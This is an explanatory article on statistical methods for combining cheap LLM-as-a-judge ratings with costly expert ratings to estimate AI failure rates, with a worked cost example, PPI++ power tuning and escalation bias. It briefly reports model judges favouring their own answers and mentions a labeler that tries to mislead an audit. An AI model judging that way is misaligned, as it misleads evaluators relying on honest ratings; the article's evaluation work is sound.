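# Deciding When to Pay for an Expert Rating in AI Evaluation

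## The quantity to be estimated and the cost of measuring it

AI developers and the outside bodies that test their systems often need to know how frequently a system fails, such as how often a medical chatbot gives advice that a physician would call wrong, or how often an AI research assistant writes a report that a specialist would send back. Few such responses come with an answer key, so an expert or another AI model has to rate them. Experts charge enough that an evaluator can afford to show them only a small part of the system's output. Using an AI model as the rater, called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM for large language model), costs a few cents or less per response, but the model's ratings will sometimes differ from the expert's.

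Evaluators can also combine model and expert ratings. The model rates every response, experts rate a sample, and the evaluator sets each response's probability of going to an expert. If the model is reasonably accurate and the evaluator sets these probabilities well, the combined estimate of the failure rate is free of the model's bias and more precise than an estimate from experts alone for the same money. A small statistical literature on how to set the probabilities builds on almost ninety years of work on survey sampling.

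### The target

A prompt, written x, is an input to the system together with the system's response. An expert who looks at the prompt gives it a rating H, which is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable. The cheap rater gives it a rating G on the same scale. The evaluator wants the average of H over a population of prompts, such as all the questions that patients will put to a chatbot this year. This average, written E[H], is the share of prompts on which the expert would find a failure, since H is always 0 or 1. The evaluator draws prompts at random from the population, and the estimate holds only for that population, so a failure rate measured on examination questions is not an estimate of the failure rate on patients' questions.

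In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) call the expert the "strong" rater and the source of cheap ratings the "weak" rater. The mathematics is the same whether the strong rater is a human specialist or a larger AI model with more time to reason, and whether the weak rater is a smaller model or even a hand-written rule.

This definition treats the expert's rating as correct, which is a limitation because experts disagree with one another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged AI answers to medical questions. The average agreement between two physicians was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. H is therefore best read as the rating that an expert drawn from the panel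 would give. Random disagreement between experts doesn't bias the average, but a mistake that the whole panel shares becomes part of the quantity being estimated, and no choice of whom to ask about which prompt will remove it.

### What a rating costs

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals compare AI work products with those of human colleagues. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work on a task for the first time. That time is worth $86 at the occupation's median wage, which the researchers consider probably too low for the experienced people they recruited. Their main results used nine comparisons for each task and model over 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 each, these would cost about $170,000 per model, although graders presumably worked faster when they saw a task again. The researchers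 also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. They published it as a cheaper proxy but still recommend human experts.

A short answer takes less time to judge than a spreadsheet or a legal brief, but the rater may charge more per hour. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of AI advice on clinical triage, paid US physicians $200 an hour, or $20 for six minutes, and physicians elsewhere $125 an hour.

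Model judges cost far less than experts. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write long research reports, the judge cost 27 cents per report and completed 2,304 report evaluations, while the human annotators who checked the judging covered twelve reports. Smaller judging tasks cost even less. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, 30,780 judgments by one model grader cost $28.70, less than a tenth of a cent each. The evaluator's decision depends on the cost ratio, which is the price of a cheap rating divided by the price of an expert rating.

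### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has $10,000. An expert rating costs $20 and a cheap rating $0.20, so the cost ratio is 0.01. Prompts are plentiful, and running the system on them costs nothing. The system's true failure rate, which the evaluator does not know, is 20%.

The cheap rater and the expert disagree on 10% of prompts. Their ratings nearly always match on four fifths of the prompts, the easy ones. Most disagreements are on the other fifth, the hard ones, perhaps because judging them takes specialist knowledge that the cheap rater lacks.

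| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all prompts | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Ratings disagree on | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of all disagreements | 20% | 80% | 100% |

### Paying only for experts

The whole budget would buy 500 expert ratings. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on the variance of H, which is the average squared distance of a rating from the mean rating. For a rating that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p), so here Var(H) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

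The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over many repetitions of the study. If the estimate is unbiased, that average is the true value. The standard error of the mean of n independent ratings is √(Var(H)/n). With 500 expert ratings and Var(H) = 0.16, it is √(0.16/500) = 0.0179, or 1.79 percentage points.

The standard error is used to calculate the 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For samples of this size, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points here, to either side of the estimate. An evaluator whose 500 ratings averaged 20% would report a failure rate between 16.5% and 23.5%.

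Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital will adopt the system only if the whole interval lies below 25%. The system's true rate is 20%, so it should pass, but an unlucky sample can produce an interval that extends above the limit. The study's statistical power, which is its chance of showing that the true rate is below the limit when it really is, is roughly 80%. If the hospital sets the limit at 23%, the power falls to roughly 40%, and the evaluator will more often than not fail to show that the system is acceptable.

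Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many expert ratings, which would cost $40,000 in the example. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side would take about 6,150 ratings and cost $123,000. The evaluator would have to pay again for each new version of the system.

### Paying only for the cheap rater

The same $10,000 buys 50,000 cheap ratings, and their standard error is tiny, about 0.2 points. The trouble is that they average to the wrong number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out why: the mean of the judge's ratings estimates how often the judge reports a given verdict, which is a different quantity from how often that verdict is true. In terms of failures,

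E[G] = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀),

where θ is the true failure rate, q₁ is the share of real failures that the cheap rater flags, and q₀ is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The number of ratings appears nowhere in the formula. The gap between E[G] and θ is the bias, and it is as large after 50,000 ratings as after fifty.

In the example, the two raters disagree at a fixed rate, which limits the bias. Each disagreement is either a false alarm, where the cheap rater flags a response that the expert would accept, or a miss. The cheap ratings average 30% if all the disagreements are false alarms and 10% if all are misses. An evaluator who relies on the cheap rater could therefore be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, more than five times the standard error of the estimate from the 500 expert ratings.

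A less extreme case is a cheap rater that is right 90% of the time on both failures and acceptable responses. It also disagrees with the expert on 10% of prompts. Since acceptable responses are four times as common as failures, false alarms outnumber misses, and the cheap ratings average 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. An evaluator with 50,000 of these ratings would report a narrow interval, from 25.6% to 26.4%, that excludes the true value of 20%.

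Collecting more ratings from this rater narrows the interval and makes it less likely to include 20%. With 100 ratings, the interval would include 20% in about seven repetitions out of ten, but with 1,000 it would do so in fewer than one in a hundred. In the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), intervals built on raw judge averages likewise contained the true value far less often than they should.

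The raw average can also be unbiased when the judge is imperfect, if false alarms and misses cancel, although Fiedler writes that it is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. They cancel in those same simulations when half the responses are correct and the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. In the running example, they would cancel if each made up 5% of prompts. An evaluator can't tell from the cheap ratings alone whether the errors cancel, so anyone who wants to rely on this needs expert ratings to check.

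The bias can still distort a comparison between two systems, because it drops out of the difference only if it is equal for both. Fiedler used two AI judges to compare the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In mathematics the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the raw ratings of one judge, Mistral Large, showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. In biology the judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. On Youden's J, which is q₁ + q₀ − 1 and runs from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

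Favouritism is another source of unequal bias. Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five models they tested rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. The best judge in that study agreed with the physicians almost as closely as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.71). Even with agreement that high, the remaining errors may fall unevenly on the systems being compared.

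### Where the disagreements lie

The evaluator can use a modest number of expert ratings to measure the cheap rater's bias and then subtract it, which is the idea behind the corrected mean. The evaluator must still decide which prompts the expert should rate.

If the evaluator in the example sends 500 randomly chosen prompts to the expert, most of the money will go to confirming ratings the cheap rater got right. About 400 of the prompts will be easy. Rating those costs $8,000 and turns up ten disagreements, or $800 per disagreement. Rating the 100 hard prompts costs $2,000 and turns up forty, or $50 per disagreement.

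An error is heteroskedastic when its expected size varies from case to case. Here, the conditional error u(x) measures that size as the expected squared gap between the expert and cheap ratings on prompts like x. When ratings are 0 or 1, the squared gap is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they match, so u(x) is the disagreement rate, which is 0.025 on easy prompts and 0.40 on hard ones. If the raters disagreed on 10% of prompts of every kind, the average error would be the same, but the evaluator would gain nothing by choosing some prompts over others for expert rating.

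Sending the expert only hard prompts would be a mistake, though. Disagreements on easy prompts make up 2% of all prompts, and if they were all in the same direction, they would shift the estimate by 2 points, which is more than the standard error of the expert-only study. Every prompt therefore needs some chance of reaching the expert. In practice, the evaluator must also predict which prompts are hard, because they are not labeled by difficulty.

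### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than AI. In 1938 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a theory of double sampling, also called two-phase sampling. As *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) recounts, the investigator measures something inexpensive on a large sample and the costly outcome on a smaller one. In 1994 James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao developed weighted estimators for missing data, which apply here because an expert rating that nobody bought is statistically a missing value. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a machine-learning model's predictions as the inexpensive measurement. A later paper, *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), identifies it with a standard tool of survey statisticians. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) made the chance of buying a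 label rise with the model's uncertainty but took the number of labels as given. In 2025 Angelopoulos and colleagues added prices, so that the cost of each rating and the cheap rating's error rate determine the share of prompts sent to the expert.

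## Combining cheap and expert ratings without bias

The corrected mean starts from the cheap ratings and uses a random sample of expert ratings to take out their bias. The evaluator builds it one prompt at a time:

1. Buy the cheap rating G.
2. Set the query probability π(x), the chance that this prompt goes to the expert, using only information available before the expert sees it.
3. Let a random number generator decide, with that probability, whether to ask the expert.
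4. If the draw comes up "no", the prompt contributes G. If it comes up "yes", buy the expert rating H, divide the gap H − G by π(x), and add the result to G.

The corrected mean is the average of these contributions over all T prompts. Writing ξ for the draw (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), the contribution of a prompt is

Δ = G + (H − G) · ξ / π(x).

Dividing by π(x) makes up for the prompts the expert doesn't rate. If π(x) is 0.25, the expert rates about one in four similar prompts, so the gap on each rated prompt has to count four times.

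### Four prompts by hand

Suppose the evaluator sets the probability at 0.10 for easy prompts and 0.25 for hard ones. These are round numbers for illustration, and later sections explain how to choose better ones. Four prompts might turn out like this:

| Prompt | G | π(x) | Draw | H | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | 0 | 0.10 | no | unknown | 0 |
| B (easy) | 1 | 0.10 | no | unknown | 1 |
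| C (hard) | 1 | 0.25 | yes | 1 | 1 + 0/0.25 = 1 |
| D (hard) | 1 | 0.25 | yes | 0 | 1 − 1/0.25 = −3 |

The average is −0.25, which is impossible for a failure rate. Four prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate, and individual contributions often fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

Prompt D shows why each correction has to be multiplied by four. The cheap rater raised a false alarm on D, and the expert would catch it in only one draw out of four. D would contribute 1 in the other three draws and 1 − 4 = −3 in the draw where the expert catches the error. Over four typical draws, these contributions average 0, the expert's rating of D. For a failure that the cheap rater missed, the contributions would be 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average 1, again the expert's rating.

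### Why the cheap rater's quality does not matter for bias

The same holds for every prompt. Keep the prompt and both its ratings fixed and average over the draw alone. Since ξ equals 1 with probability π(x), its average is π(x), and

E[Δ] = G + (H − G) · π(x)/π(x) = H.

G cancels, so each prompt's expected contribution is its expert rating, and the expected value of the corrected mean is E[H], the failure rate that the evaluator wants. This holds however often G is right, so a bad cheap rater makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove the corresponding result for weighted sums of human toxicity labels, and point out that it holds even for a labeler that knows the human labels and tries to mislead the audit.

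The proof requires π(x) to be above zero for every prompt. If it is zero for some prompts, the expert never rates them, and any error in G on those prompts stays in the average. The evaluator must also know π(x), because the estimate divides by it. If a reviewer browses the system's output and rates whatever catches her eye, each response has some chance of selection, but that chance is unknown. The same problem arises if the expert skips some of the prompts sent to her, because the true probability for those prompts is then lower than the recorded one.

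Finally, G must not depend on the outcome of the draw for the same prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues still let the cheap rater and the query probabilities change as expert ratings come in, provided each prompt's values depend only on earlier prompts.

### How precise the estimate is

A prompt's contribution differs from the true failure rate partly because prompts differ from one another, and partly because the draw moves the contribution away from H. The spread between prompts is Var(H). To find the spread that the draw adds, hold the ratings fixed again. The variance of ξ is π(1 − π), so the variance of (H − G) · ξ/π is

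(H − G)² · π(1 − π)/π² = (H − G)² · (1/π − 1).

The draw's effect averages zero whatever H is, so the two sources of variation are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaged over prompts like x, the squared gap becomes the conditional error u(x), which gives the formula that Zrnic and Candès use:

Var(Δ) = Var(H) + E[u(X) · (1/π(X) − 1)].

Dividing by T gives the variance of the corrected mean.

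Var(H) is the variance that would remain if the expert rated every prompt, and only using more prompts can reduce its effect. E[u(X)(1/π(X) − 1)] is the variance added by leaving some prompts without an expert rating. A prompt adds nothing to this term if the two raters always agree on prompts of that kind, or if the expert is certain to rate it. Otherwise, its conditional error is multiplied by 3 at a query probability of 0.25, by 9 at 0.10 and by 99 at 0.01.

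With the illustrative probabilities, easy prompts add 0.8 × 0.025 × 9 = 0.18 to the variance and hard prompts add 0.2 × 0.40 × 3 = 0.24. Adding Var(H) = 0.16 gives a total of 0.58. A contribution therefore has more than three times the variance of a plain expert rating, but it is much cheaper. On average, 13% of prompts go to the expert, so the average cost per prompt is $0.20 + 0.13 × $20 = $2.80. The $10,000 budget covers about 3,570 prompts, with expert ratings for about 464 of them, and the standard error is √(0.58/3,570), or 1.27 percentage points. The expert-only study had a standard error of 1.79 points and would need 985 expert ratings, costing $19,700, to match the corrected mean.

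The evaluator doesn't need to know u(x) to calculate a confidence interval. The contributions already contain both kinds of variation, so their sample standard deviation s is enough:

corrected mean ± 1.96 · s/√T.

In the example, the interval extends 2.5 points to either side instead of 3.5. If the hospital from the previous section sets its limit at 23%, the chance of showing that the system passes rises from roughly 40% to roughly 65%. Zrnic and Candès prove that the probability that such an interval contains the true value approaches 95% as the number of prompts grows. It approaches 95% slowly when some query probabilities are tiny, because a few enormous contributions then dominate the average.

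### Prediction-powered inference and the tuning factor

When every prompt has the same query probability, the corrected mean is the prediction-powered estimate of a mean, the version most evaluators of AI systems have used. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of applications to AI evaluation and notes that most assume a sampling scheme that does not depend on earlier ratings.

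Prediction-powered inference in its original form can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the cheap rater. If the cheap rater tossed a coin for each response, the gap H − G would have a variance of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, compared with 0.16 for H alone. Paying for the cheap ratings would then make the estimate's variance about two and a half times as large.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying every cheap rating by a factor λ, a step they call power tuning. For a mean, the estimate becomes

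(average of H) + λ · (average of G without expert ratings − average of G with expert ratings).

The term in brackets compares the cheap ratings of two random samples from the same population. Its expected value is zero, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. With λ = 0 it is the plain average of the expert ratings, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The variance is smallest at

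λ* = Cov(H, G) / ((1 + r) · Var(G)),

where Cov(H, G) is the covariance, which measures how far the two ratings rise and fall together, and r is the number of prompts with an expert rating divided by the number without one. For the coin-tossing rater the covariance is zero, so λ* is zero and the coin tosses drop out.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested the method on simulated outcomes with a variance of 1, and produced the predictions by adding noise to those outcomes. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a λ of about 0.99 when expert ratings are scarce, and the tuned intervals were about as wide as those of prediction-powered inference. With a standard deviation of 2, λ falls to about 0.2, and the intervals were close to those from the true outcomes alone. At the middle noise level, where λ is about 0.5, the tuned intervals were clearly narrower than both. In large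 samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the average of the expert ratings.

That formula assumes one query probability for all prompts. For unequal probabilities, *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* replaces G with λG throughout the contribution, so that Δ = λG + (H − λG) · ξ/π(x). The proof of unbiasedness goes through as before, and the best value is

λ* = E[HG · (1/π(X) − 1)] / E[G² · (1/π(X) − 1)].

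If ratings are 0 or 1 and the probability is uniform, λ* is the share of the cheap rater's flags that the expert would confirm. In the running example, if false alarms and misses were equally common, the cheap rater would flag 20% of prompts and the expert would confirm three quarters of those, so λ* would be 0.75. The average squared gap would fall modestly, from 0.10 to 0.0875.

This version lacks the guarantee of PPI++. At λ = 0 the contribution is H · ξ/π(x), which is equivalent to dividing the sum of the expert ratings by the number the evaluator expected to buy instead of the number actually bought. Chance variation in the number bought adds noise. With a uniform probability of 0.10 and the example's failure rate, the variance is about 22% higher than for the plain expert average. An evaluator who finds the cheap rater useless should therefore go back to the plain average if the probabilities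 were uniform.

The evaluator has to estimate λ* from the ratings. Estimating it from an earlier batch keeps the corrected mean exactly unbiased, but using the same expert ratings to estimate λ* and to correct the mean introduces a bias that vanishes as the sample grows. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which estimating such a factor from few labels added substantial uncertainty.

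### Correcting with error rates instead

A different correction treats the judge as a measuring instrument with known error rates. The previous section gave the formula for the average cheap rating in terms of the true failure rate θ, the share of failures flagged (q₁) and the share of acceptable responses passed (q₀). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves it for θ:

θ = (E[G] + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

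The cheap rater that was right 90% of the time on both kinds of response gave a raw average of 26%. The formula corrects this to (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 20%, which is the true value.

The evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from expert ratings, and dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies any error in those estimates, especially when the judge is close to guessing and the divisor is close to zero. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, giving 56 judge-and-model pairs. Even under idealized assumptions, this correction needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit in only six of the pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, it needed fewer in none.

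The correction also requires the error rates in the expert-rated sample to match those in the population. Evaluators who send mostly hard prompts to the expert will measure unusually high error rates and overcorrect unless they weight each prompt by 1/π(x). The corrected mean already includes this weighting, so it is the more natural choice when the expert sees some kinds of prompt more often than others.

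### Escalation without a correction

Many evaluation pipelines send the expert only the prompts on which the cheap rater seems unsure, accept the cheap rating everywhere else, and average the resulting ratings into a final score. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) starts from the same principle, that experts should label only where the judge is least sure. This practice is a sensible way to correct as many individual ratings as possible with limited expert hours, but it is a flawed way to estimate a failure rate because the easy prompts have zero probability of being sent to the expert.

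Suppose the evaluator in the example can identify the hard prompts perfectly and escalates all of them. Each prompt then costs $0.20 + 0.2 × $20 = $4.20 on average, so the budget covers about 2,380 prompts. The standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.27 points for the corrected mean. But no expert has checked the easy prompts. If the disagreements there, which affect 2% of all prompts, are all false alarms, the estimate will center on 22%. The 95% interval would then contain the true 20% in only about a third of repetitions, and almost never with ten times the budget.

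If false alarms and misses on easy prompts cancel, the shortcut is unbiased and much more accurate than the corrected mean. In this example, its total error, including both bias and random error, is lower than the corrected mean's as long as its bias is below about one point. This means that neither false alarms nor misses can outnumber the other by more than roughly three to one. An evaluator who escalates only hard prompts cannot check whether this condition holds.

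We have reason to expect lopsided errors. Yue and Vance compared AI labels with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. The workers called 7.6% of the comments toxic, whereas Claude Haiku flagged 22%. Much of the excess came from comments that addressed someone as "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it or similar words at least four times. A single crowd worker, measured against the others, flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Errors that share a cause tend to run in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

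The shortcut also depends on the cheap rater being unsure when it is wrong. Lail found that a judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error. Choi and colleagues likewise warn that an audit concentrated on low-confidence answers can miss errors among the confident ones. They connect this to verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analyzed in 1983. This bias arises when the result of an inexpensive test influences who receives the definitive one.

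The paper also calculates the range of failure rates consistent with the expert ratings alone, assuming nothing about the prompts the expert didn't rate. Suppose the expert rates all the hard prompts, a fifth of the total, and finds that half are failures. The overall failure rate could be anything from 10%, if every easy response is acceptable, to 90%, if none is. The pipeline's result is much narrower only because it relies on the cheap rater for the easy prompts.

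The evaluator can remove the bias by sending the expert a random tenth of the easy prompts as well as every hard one. The budget then covers about 1,720 prompts, including about 138 easy ones with expert ratings, and the corrected mean has a standard error of 1.4 points. This is higher than the shortcut's apparent standard error, because the evaluator must use those 138 ratings to estimate an error that the shortcut treated as zero, but lower than the expert-only study's 1.79 points.

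Choi and colleagues tested a simple design of this kind, without a separate judge. They grouped a model's answers by its reported confidence, drew a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. The benchmark's answer key served as the human auditor. Over 5,000 repetitions, the estimates of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro accuracy averaged close to the true value of 80.54% at every budget. Reported confidence was badly calibrated for several of the models, but this cannot bias the estimates because the method uses confidence only to form the groups.

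### Guarantees for individual judgments

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses escalation with a rigorous guarantee, though for a different goal. A judge compares two AI responses and picks the better one. If its confidence falls below a threshold, the comparison passes to a stronger and more expensive model. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the method gives no verdict.

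The user chooses a level of agreement with human preferences, such as 85%, and the method sets the thresholds to meet it. It starts with a very strict threshold and counts the disagreements above it in a calibration set of human-labeled comparisons (500 in the main experiments). From that count it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, and it relaxes the threshold step by step as long as the limit stays below 15%. The verdicts it does give will then agree with humans at least 85% of the time, with a probability that the user also chooses (90% in the experiments).

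The guarantee held in tests. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the method reached the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave a verdict on 63% of the comparisons, and the most expensive judge, GPT-4, supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. GPT-4 never reached the target when it judged every comparison alone. On a summarization dataset with a 90% target, the method reached the target in 90.8% of splits and gave a verdict on 56% of the comparisons.

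A user who acts on verdicts one at a time, for instance to pick which of two responses to keep, needs this guarantee, but it does not produce an unbiased average. The method may disagree with humans on 15% of the comparisons it judges, and those disagreements could all favor the same system, which would shift its win rate among those comparisons by 15 points. Leaving out the comparisons where the method abstains also removes the more contested cases. When Jung and colleagues collected extra human annotations, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons where the method had abstained, against 90% on the rest.

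An evaluator can use the cascade as the cheap rater. The evaluator sends a human expert every comparison on which the cascade abstains (a query probability of 1) and a random share of those on which it gives a verdict. The corrected mean is then an unbiased estimate of the average human verdict over all the comparisons.

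## Choosing one expert rate for all prompts

Before deciding which prompts most need an expert, the evaluator has to settle whether the cheap rater is worth its price and what share of prompts the expert should see. The evaluator can settle both with the simplest policy, which gives every prompt the same query probability p. Because p doesn't vary, only the average size of the cheap rater's errors matters. That average is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of u(x) over all prompts. With ratings of 0 or 1, it is the overall disagreement rate, which is 0.10 in the running example.

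### The best rate

Let c_h be the price of an expert rating and c_g the price of a cheap one. Each prompt costs c_h · p + c_g on average, so a budget B covers B/(c_h · p + c_g) prompts. A higher rate makes each prompt's contribution less noisy but leaves money for fewer prompts. With the same probability everywhere, the variance of one contribution is Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p, and dividing by the number of prompts gives the variance of the corrected mean:

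(1/B) · (c_h · p + c_g) · (Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p).

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms, and only two of them contain p:

c_h · (Var(H) − MSE) · p + c_g · MSE/p.

A sum of the form a·p + b/p, with a and b positive, is smallest where its two terms are equal, at p = √(b/a). The best rate is therefore

p* = √[(c_g/c_h) · MSE/(Var(H) − MSE)].

This is Proposition 1 of Angelopoulos and colleagues. The expert rate rises with the cheap rater's error and with the price of its ratings. It doesn't depend on the budget, so an evaluator with twice the budget should collect ratings for twice as many prompts at the same expert rate.

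In the running example, p* = √(0.01 × 0.10/0.06), or 12.9%. A prompt then costs $2.78 on average, so $10,000 covers about 3,590 prompts, and the expert rates about 464 of them. The standard error is 1.52 percentage points, compared with 1.79 for the expert-only study. Reaching 1.52 points with experts alone would take about 689 ratings, costing $13,800.

The evaluator doesn't know MSE or Var(H) in advance, but rough values are enough. Setting the rate at half or twice the optimum raises the standard error only from 1.52 to 1.55 points. Larger mistakes increase the error much more, especially when the rate is too low. At a rate of 1%, the standard error would be 2.0 points, worse than not using the cheap rater at all.

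A simulation in *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for the software package glide, shows that the formula can give nearly the right expert rate even from an unrepresentative sample. The task is to measure how often a customer-service assistant makes things up. Human ratings cost $10 each, model ratings cost $0.05, and the budget is $6,000. The evaluator first buys both ratings for 150 conversations, which have a failure rate of 14.7% when the true rate is 10%. From this sample, glide sets the expert rate at 9.3%, while the true values would have given 8.9%. The two rates are close because the formula uses only the ratio of MSE to Var(H) from the sample, and that ratio was close to its true value.

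The package spends the remaining money on rating 4,669 more conversations, 425 of which also get a human rating. The final interval is 7.3% to 11.3%, or ±2.0 points. Spending the same total budget on 600 human ratings would typically give an interval of ±2.4 points.

### How prices change the plan

The best rate grows with the square root of the cost ratio. The table shows the formula's results for the running example at different prices for the cheap rating, with the expert still charging $20.

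| Price of a cheap rating | Expert rate | Prompts | Expert ratings | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 4.1% | 11,950 | 488 | 1.45 |
| $0.20 | 12.9% | 3,590 | 464 | 1.52 |
| $1.00 | 28.9% | 1,480 | 426 | 1.66 |
| $2.00 | 40.8% | 980 | 402 | 1.76 |
| $4.00 | 57.7% | 640 | 371 | 1.90 |
| Experts only | 100% | 500 | 500 | 1.79 |

Lowering the price of model ratings soon stops helping. Cutting it from $0.20 to $0.02 lowers the standard error by only 0.07 points, because expert ratings already take up 93% of the budget. Even if model ratings were free and prompts unlimited, the evaluator would spread 500 expert ratings over very many prompts, and the standard error would still be √(0.10/500), or 1.41 points. Only a more accurate cheap rater or a better use of its ratings would lower the error further.

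The example assumes that running the system costs nothing. An AI agent that works for an hour on each task may cost more to run than to judge, and the evaluator pays for that run whether or not an expert sees the result. The running cost should therefore be added to c_g in the formula. At $1 per run, the best rate in the example would rise from 12.9% to 32%.

The supply of prompts can also be limited. If the evaluator had only 1,000 prompts, the budget would allow $10 per prompt, and the best plan would be to buy a cheap rating for every prompt and spend the rest on expert ratings for 49% of them. The standard error would be 1.63 points, so the shortage of prompts would remove more than a third of the gain over the expert-only study.

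### When the cheap rater is not worth buying

As MSE approaches Var(H), the formula for p* gives ever higher rates, and it reaches 1 when

MSE = c_h/(c_h + c_g) · Var(H).

From that point on, under Proposition 1, every prompt goes to the expert. In the example, this happens when the raters disagree on 15.8% of prompts.

That threshold favors the cheap rater too much, because Proposition 1 counts the price of the cheap rating even at an expert rate of 1. At that rate the cheap rating cancels out of every contribution, so an evaluator who relies on experts alone wouldn't buy it. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave this price out of the expert-only baseline in their simulations, but they do not derive the resulting break-even point, which follows from their formulas in a few lines.

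At the best rate, the product of cost per prompt and variance per contribution is

(√(c_h · MSE) + √(c_g · (Var(H) − MSE)))².

For an expert-only study the product is c_h · Var(H). Write r for the cost ratio c_g/c_h and m for MSE/Var(H). Dividing both products by c_h · Var(H) and taking square roots, the cheap rater pays for itself if

√m + √(r(1 − m)) < 1.

Move √m to the right-hand side, square, and write 1 − m as (1 − √m)(1 + √m). One factor of 1 − √m cancels, leaving r(1 + √m) < 1 − √m, or

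MSE/Var(H) < ((1 − r)/(1 + r))².

With a cost ratio of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.96, so the cheap rater in the example is worth buying if it disagrees with the expert on fewer than 15.4% of prompts, barely stricter than the 15.8% from Proposition 1. The gap between the two conditions grows as the cost ratio rises, which can easily happen if the "expert" is itself a large AI model. At a cost ratio of 0.2, Proposition 1 allows a cheap rater with an MSE of up to 83% of Var(H), but the true break-even point is 44%. The running example is between the two at 62.5%, so the $4 row of the table has a higher standard error than the expert-only study, even though the formula gives a rate of 58%. In the example, the evaluator should pay at most $2.34 for a cheap rating.

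The condition is harder to meet when failures are rare. For a failure rate θ, Var(H) is θ(1 − θ), which is less than θ, so the cheap rater has to disagree with the expert less often than the system fails. If the system fails on 5% of prompts, a cheap rater that costs 1% of the expert's price has to disagree on fewer than 4.6% of them, so one that agrees with the expert 95% of the time does not meet the condition.

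Overall agreement can therefore be a poor guide to whether a cheap rater is useful. Suppose a rater flags 5% of this system's responses at random. It will agree with the expert on 90.5% of prompts and its average will be exactly right, but its ratings carry no information about which responses failed.

### What power tuning changes

Power tuning, the step from PPI++ that scales the cheap ratings by a factor λ, relaxes the requirement. With the best λ, the derivation above goes through unchanged except that Var(H) · (1 − ρ²) takes the place of MSE. Here ρ is the correlation between the two ratings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. The cheap rater now pays for itself if

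ρ > 2√r/(1 + r),

or about 0.20 at a cost ratio of 0.01. That is a low bar. A rater can fail the condition on MSE, for instance because it raises many false alarms, and still be worth buying once the evaluator gives its ratings less weight.

In the running example, if false alarms and misses are equally common, the correlation is 0.69. If the evaluator knows the best λ, tuning lowers the best expert rate to 10.6% and the standard error from 1.52 to 1.42 points.

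### How much a uniform rate can save

If the cheap ratings are free and unlimited, tuning reduces the number of expert ratings needed for a given precision by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). Halving the number requires a correlation ρ of at least 0.707. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only a quarter.

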